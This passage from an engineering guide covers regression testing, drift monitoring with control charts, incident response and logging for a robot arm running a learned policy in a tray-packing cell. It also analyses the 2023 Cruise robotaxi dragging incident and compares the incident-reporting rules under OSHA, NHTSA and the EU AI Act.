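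| New packaging | Safety tests, results for other parts | Barcode check, picks of the affected parts on several days |
| New scanner settings | Success rates, if the arm's speed is unchanged | All 60 safety tests |

Ando recommends that regression tests cover timing and safety as well as competence, because an update can also change how often the robot stops for no reason and how much work it makes for people. If the policy runs on the vendor's server, the contract should forbid changes without notice, because otherwise the factory could start a shift with a policy that nobody there has tested.

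### Counting lost successes

A regression test is most informative when the old and new versions start from the same states. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Shared Executable Stacks for Zero-Shot Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation*, used such a test on software that an AI coding agent kept rewriting. One update raised successes from 7 to 11 in 50 simulated attempts. On one task, placing an object in a basket, both versions succeeded in five out of ten attempts, but the new version succeeded from two starting states where the old one had failed and failed from two where it had succeeded. The rules allowed at most one such loss per task, so the researchers' system rejected the update.

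That rule may be too strict for a policy with random outcomes. If each attempt at the basket task had a 50% chance of success, an identical copy of the old version would have an 81% chance of failing from at least two of the five states where the old version had succeeded. The factory can rerun the old version from the same states, count how many results change by chance, and set the limit above that number.

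Counting the attempts that go from success to failure reveals problems that an average hides. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tests 14 policies with and without a change to the simulated scene in the middle of the task. The policy SmolVLA had the smallest fall in success rate, 11 percentage points, but it succeeded in only 26% of attempts without the change, so its rate had little room to fall. When the scene changed, SmolVLA failed in 56% of the attempts that had otherwise succeeded, the largest share of any policy.

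For the tray-packing cell, the regression set could contain 120 picks, with each of the 12 parts picked from ten marked positions. This would expose a part that the new version can no longer handle, but it might miss a general decline. If the failure rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the expected number of failures would rise only from about four to seven.

The company can detect smaller changes with a staged release. If it has ten such cells, it can run the new version in one for ten shifts. At the old rate of 3%, about 180 of the 6,000 picks would fail, with a standard deviation of 13, so a rise to 240 failures, or 4%, would stand out clearly. The trial cell should have typical parts and lighting.

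Rolling back to the old version needs testing because that version may no longer suit the cell. For example, if the factory replaced the camera after the update, nobody has tried the old policy with the new camera. The saved copy of the old version should include the weights, controller, instruction, settings and monitor thresholds, and the rollback test should end with a run of the regression set.

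### Catching drift in the operating records

A runtime monitor judges one pick at a time, while drift shows up in counts over many picks. The factory planned for 18 failed picks a shift, or 3%, and can use this as its baseline. If failures are independent and the rate is constant, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The usual limit of three standard deviations is

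18 + 3√18 = 30.7,

so the chart raises an alert at 31. A healthy cell would reach 31 in about one shift in 300, or slightly less than once a year.

During commissioning, only about 13 picks failed per shift, and a chart with that figure as its baseline would raise an alert at 25 failures. This lower baseline is useful for detecting changes in the cell's performance, while the higher one shows when the cell performs worse than promised. The alert limit also has to be adjusted for the number of picks. In a half shift of 300 picks, the higher baseline is 9 failures and its limit is 18.

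Failures often come in clusters, since one oily tote can spoil eight picks in a row. The counts then vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution. The factory can measure the standard deviation over several dozen normal shifts. If it is 6 instead of 4.2, the limit should be 18 + 3 × 6 = 36. With the old limit of 31, a typical model of clustered counts gives seven or eight false alerts a year, and staff may start to ignore the chart.

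Slow changes need another kind of chart. Suppose worn pads raise the average from 18 to 24 failures a shift. A limit of 31 would take about ten shifts to catch this, because most counts would still fall below it. A cumulative chart adds up small excesses:

*C*_t = max(0, *C*_(t−1) + *x*_t − 21),

where *x*_t is the number of failures in shift *t*, and 21 lies halfway between the healthy and the worn rate. With an alert at *C* = 15, five shifts with 22, 26, 24, 25 and 23 failures give totals of 1, 6, 9, 13 and 15. The chart raises the alert in the fifth shift although no single count came near 31. On average it would catch this change in five or six shifts, with false alerts about as rare as before if failures are independent. Clustering calls for a higher threshold here too.

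The total failure count can hide a problem with one part. Each of the 12 parts accounts for about 50 picks and 1.5 failures a shift. If one part's failures triple, the total rises only from 18 to 21, so each part needs its own cumulative chart. Retries and cycle times may reveal a worn gripper earlier, while the arm still succeeds on its second or third try. An unusually low count, such as five failures in a full shift, also deserves attention because people might be clearing jams without recording them.

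### Responding to an incident

Suppose the tray-packing arm throws a steel part onto the walkway and injures someone's foot. The factory's response should follow a fixed order:

1. Make the cell safe. Stop the arm and block every restart, including remote ones. Nobody moves the arm until someone has checked whether it is touching or trapping a person.
2. Care for people. Call the emergency services and free anyone who is trapped, using the method that staff practised.
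3. Preserve the evidence. Copy the logs and the exact software version before a restart overwrites them or installs a waiting update. Keep the part, the tote and the gripper pads.
4. Suspend the same policy on other robots until somebody knows whether the cause is local.
5. Reproduce the event, first from the recordings and then on the arm with the walkway closed.
6. Look for causes beyond the model, such as worn pads, a missing barrier or pressure to skip checks.
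7. Narrow the operating envelope to exclude the conditions that led to the event.
8. Recommission the cell, repeating every test that the findings or the repair have put in doubt.

Engineers can reproduce the event by feeding the recorded images and random noise into the saved policy. If it outputs the same action chunk, they know that the policy commanded the throw, but not why. If it doesn't, the version or a setting probably differs from the one that was running.

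Agia describes a method that can help with the second question by using influence functions, a statistical technique, to estimate which training demonstrations contributed most to a success or failure. Engineers might find, for instance, that the arm swings too fast because of a few careless demonstrations. The method searches only the training data, so it cannot reveal that a supervisor had switched off the scanner or that a worker had walked into a running cell, as in the 2018 death described earlier.

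Recommissioning can seldom prove that a rare failure has gone. If a robot arm has thrown one part in 60,000 picks, 1,000 test picks would produce an average of about 0.02 throws even if nobody had fixed anything. The factory should therefore put up a barrier that stops thrown parts. Engineers can test the barrier directly by throwing parts at it.

### What the logs must contain

| Record | Contents | Use after an incident |
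|---|---|---|
| Images | The exact frames the policy received | Check whether the part and any person were visible |
| Robot state | Joint positions, gripper force, motor currents | Check whether the arm followed its commands |
| Action chunks | Every predicted chunk, its random noise and the steps carried out | Repeat the policy's calculation |
| Alarms and stops | Monitor scores, thresholds, scanner signals | Find out whether a warning came in time |
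| Human inputs | Button presses, remote commands, gate openings, restarts | Separate the policy's actions from people's |
| Site conditions | Part number, light, camera angle, network delay | Check whether the cell was inside its envelope |
| Versions | Weights, instruction, settings, calibration | Restore the system as it was |

All clocks have to agree, because a difference of half a second could reverse the apparent order of an alarm and an impact. Ando recommends basing evidence on time-stamped machine data wherever possible, and not only on labels people add afterwards. An operator's note that "the arm jerked" is still useful, but the joint readings show when it jerked and how far it moved.

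The images are small enough to store in full. If the policy takes two images of 224 by 224 pixels every 0.4 seconds, an eight-hour shift produces about 22 gigabytes before compression. The factory could keep everything for a few weeks and keep recordings of incidents permanently. Because the images may show staff on the walkway, the factory also needs rules on who may see them.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

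One of the best documented incidents with an automated machine occurred in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from investigations that Cruise had commissioned. The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her some 20 feet (6 metres).

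The software chose its response to a collision partly by the location of the impact. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), it classed this collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over instead of staying where it was. The engineering firm Exponent found that an error in the map data also contributed, according to a summary of its analysis published by Cruise. The software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane.

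Pulling over was meant to reduce risk by getting the car out of traffic, but it added to the injuries of the woman underneath. The car's body hid part of the scene from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The car eventually stopped because its wheels were slipping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

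Cruise described the first impact as unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's finding that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. A search for a broken component would therefore have missed the cause, because parts that work as designed can still cause a serious accident together.

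The company's response made matters worse. A review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, released by Cruise (2024), found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Staff relied on a video to show the dragging, but poor internet connections probably disrupted it in three meetings, and nobody in those meetings described the dragging aloud. San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments saw the whole video and discussed it.

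The 2024 *Consent Order* from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, states that Cruise left the dragging out of the written reports it filed after one day and after ten days, although it had sent the regulator the full video. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and then, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000.

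The commissioned review is better evidence for the timeline than for motives. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm did not interview regulators and found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead them. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a charge of giving a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

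Much of the case concerns traffic, but several lessons apply to other robots:

- After contact with a person, a robot should not start a new movement by itself. The contact may have blinded the sensors or confused the software that would choose the movement. If an arm has pinned somebody, trained staff should release them.
- Recording has to continue after the first stop. Early clips sent to Cruise's remote staff showed the collision but not the dragging.
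- People who know about an injury have to tell those in charge. Remote staff saw the event almost at once, but the crisis team did not establish that the car had dragged her until more than six hours later. A bystander, not Cruise, called the emergency services.
- A rare fault is still urgent in a large fleet. Cruise estimated that such a collision could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. If its 950 cars each drove 30,000 miles a year, that would mean one every four months to three and a half years.
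- Written reports should describe everything the machine did, including its behaviour after the first impact.

Cruise installed its correction on supervised test cars first and planned to install it on the driverless fleet before restarting that fleet. A factory can similarly run a corrected policy in one guarded cell first.

### Reporting duties and missing near misses

Three sets of rules show how much the requirements depend on the type of machine and the harm. The crash-reporting entry describes the rules in force at the time of the Cruise crash. NHTSA has since amended them.

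| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety (OSHA) | Employer | Death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the others |
| US automated driving (NHTSA) | Named manufacturers and operators | Specified crashes | One day, with an update on the tenth day |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident, such as death or serious harm to health or property | Usually 15 days at most, 10 for a death |

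An injury at the tray-packing cell would fall under workplace rules wherever the factory is. The American report must include a brief description of the event but need not include the version of the robot's policy, so an investigator could not use such reports to find every injury linked to one update. The AI Act's reporting duty may not apply to the cell, because the cell's picking policy may not count as high-risk and the EU is moving the Act's requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation.

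None of the three sets of rules generally requires reports of near misses. Britain's workplace rules do cover certain dangerous events that injure nobody, such as the collapse of lifting equipment, but they don't list unexpected robot movements. The OECD collects AI incidents and hazards from news reports, which seldom mention near misses such as a part landing on an empty walkway. No public body appears to systematically collect reports of near misses involving learned robot policies.

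Incident reporting is only somewhat better in road traffic. When NHTSA investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it had two mandatory crash reports and relied on public reports for two other cases, in which cars encroached on people in crosswalks.

An absence of injuries is weak evidence of low risk unless near misses are also recorded. Suppose 50 tray-packing cells run for a year without an injury. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as three injuries a year across all 50 cells. If the operators also recorded 40 parts landing on walkways, and somebody stands in the landing spot 1% of the time, the expected rate would be 0.4 injuries a year, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.5. This estimate assumes the 1% is right, which a factory can measure with a scanner.

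Public records also need exposure and version data so that people can calculate incident rates. NHTSA's order required Cruise to report its mileage and important software updates every 90 days. The equivalent for the 50 cells would be the number of picks made with each policy version. If half the near misses came from an update used for only a tenth of the picks, the operators would have a reason to withdraw it before it injured anyone.
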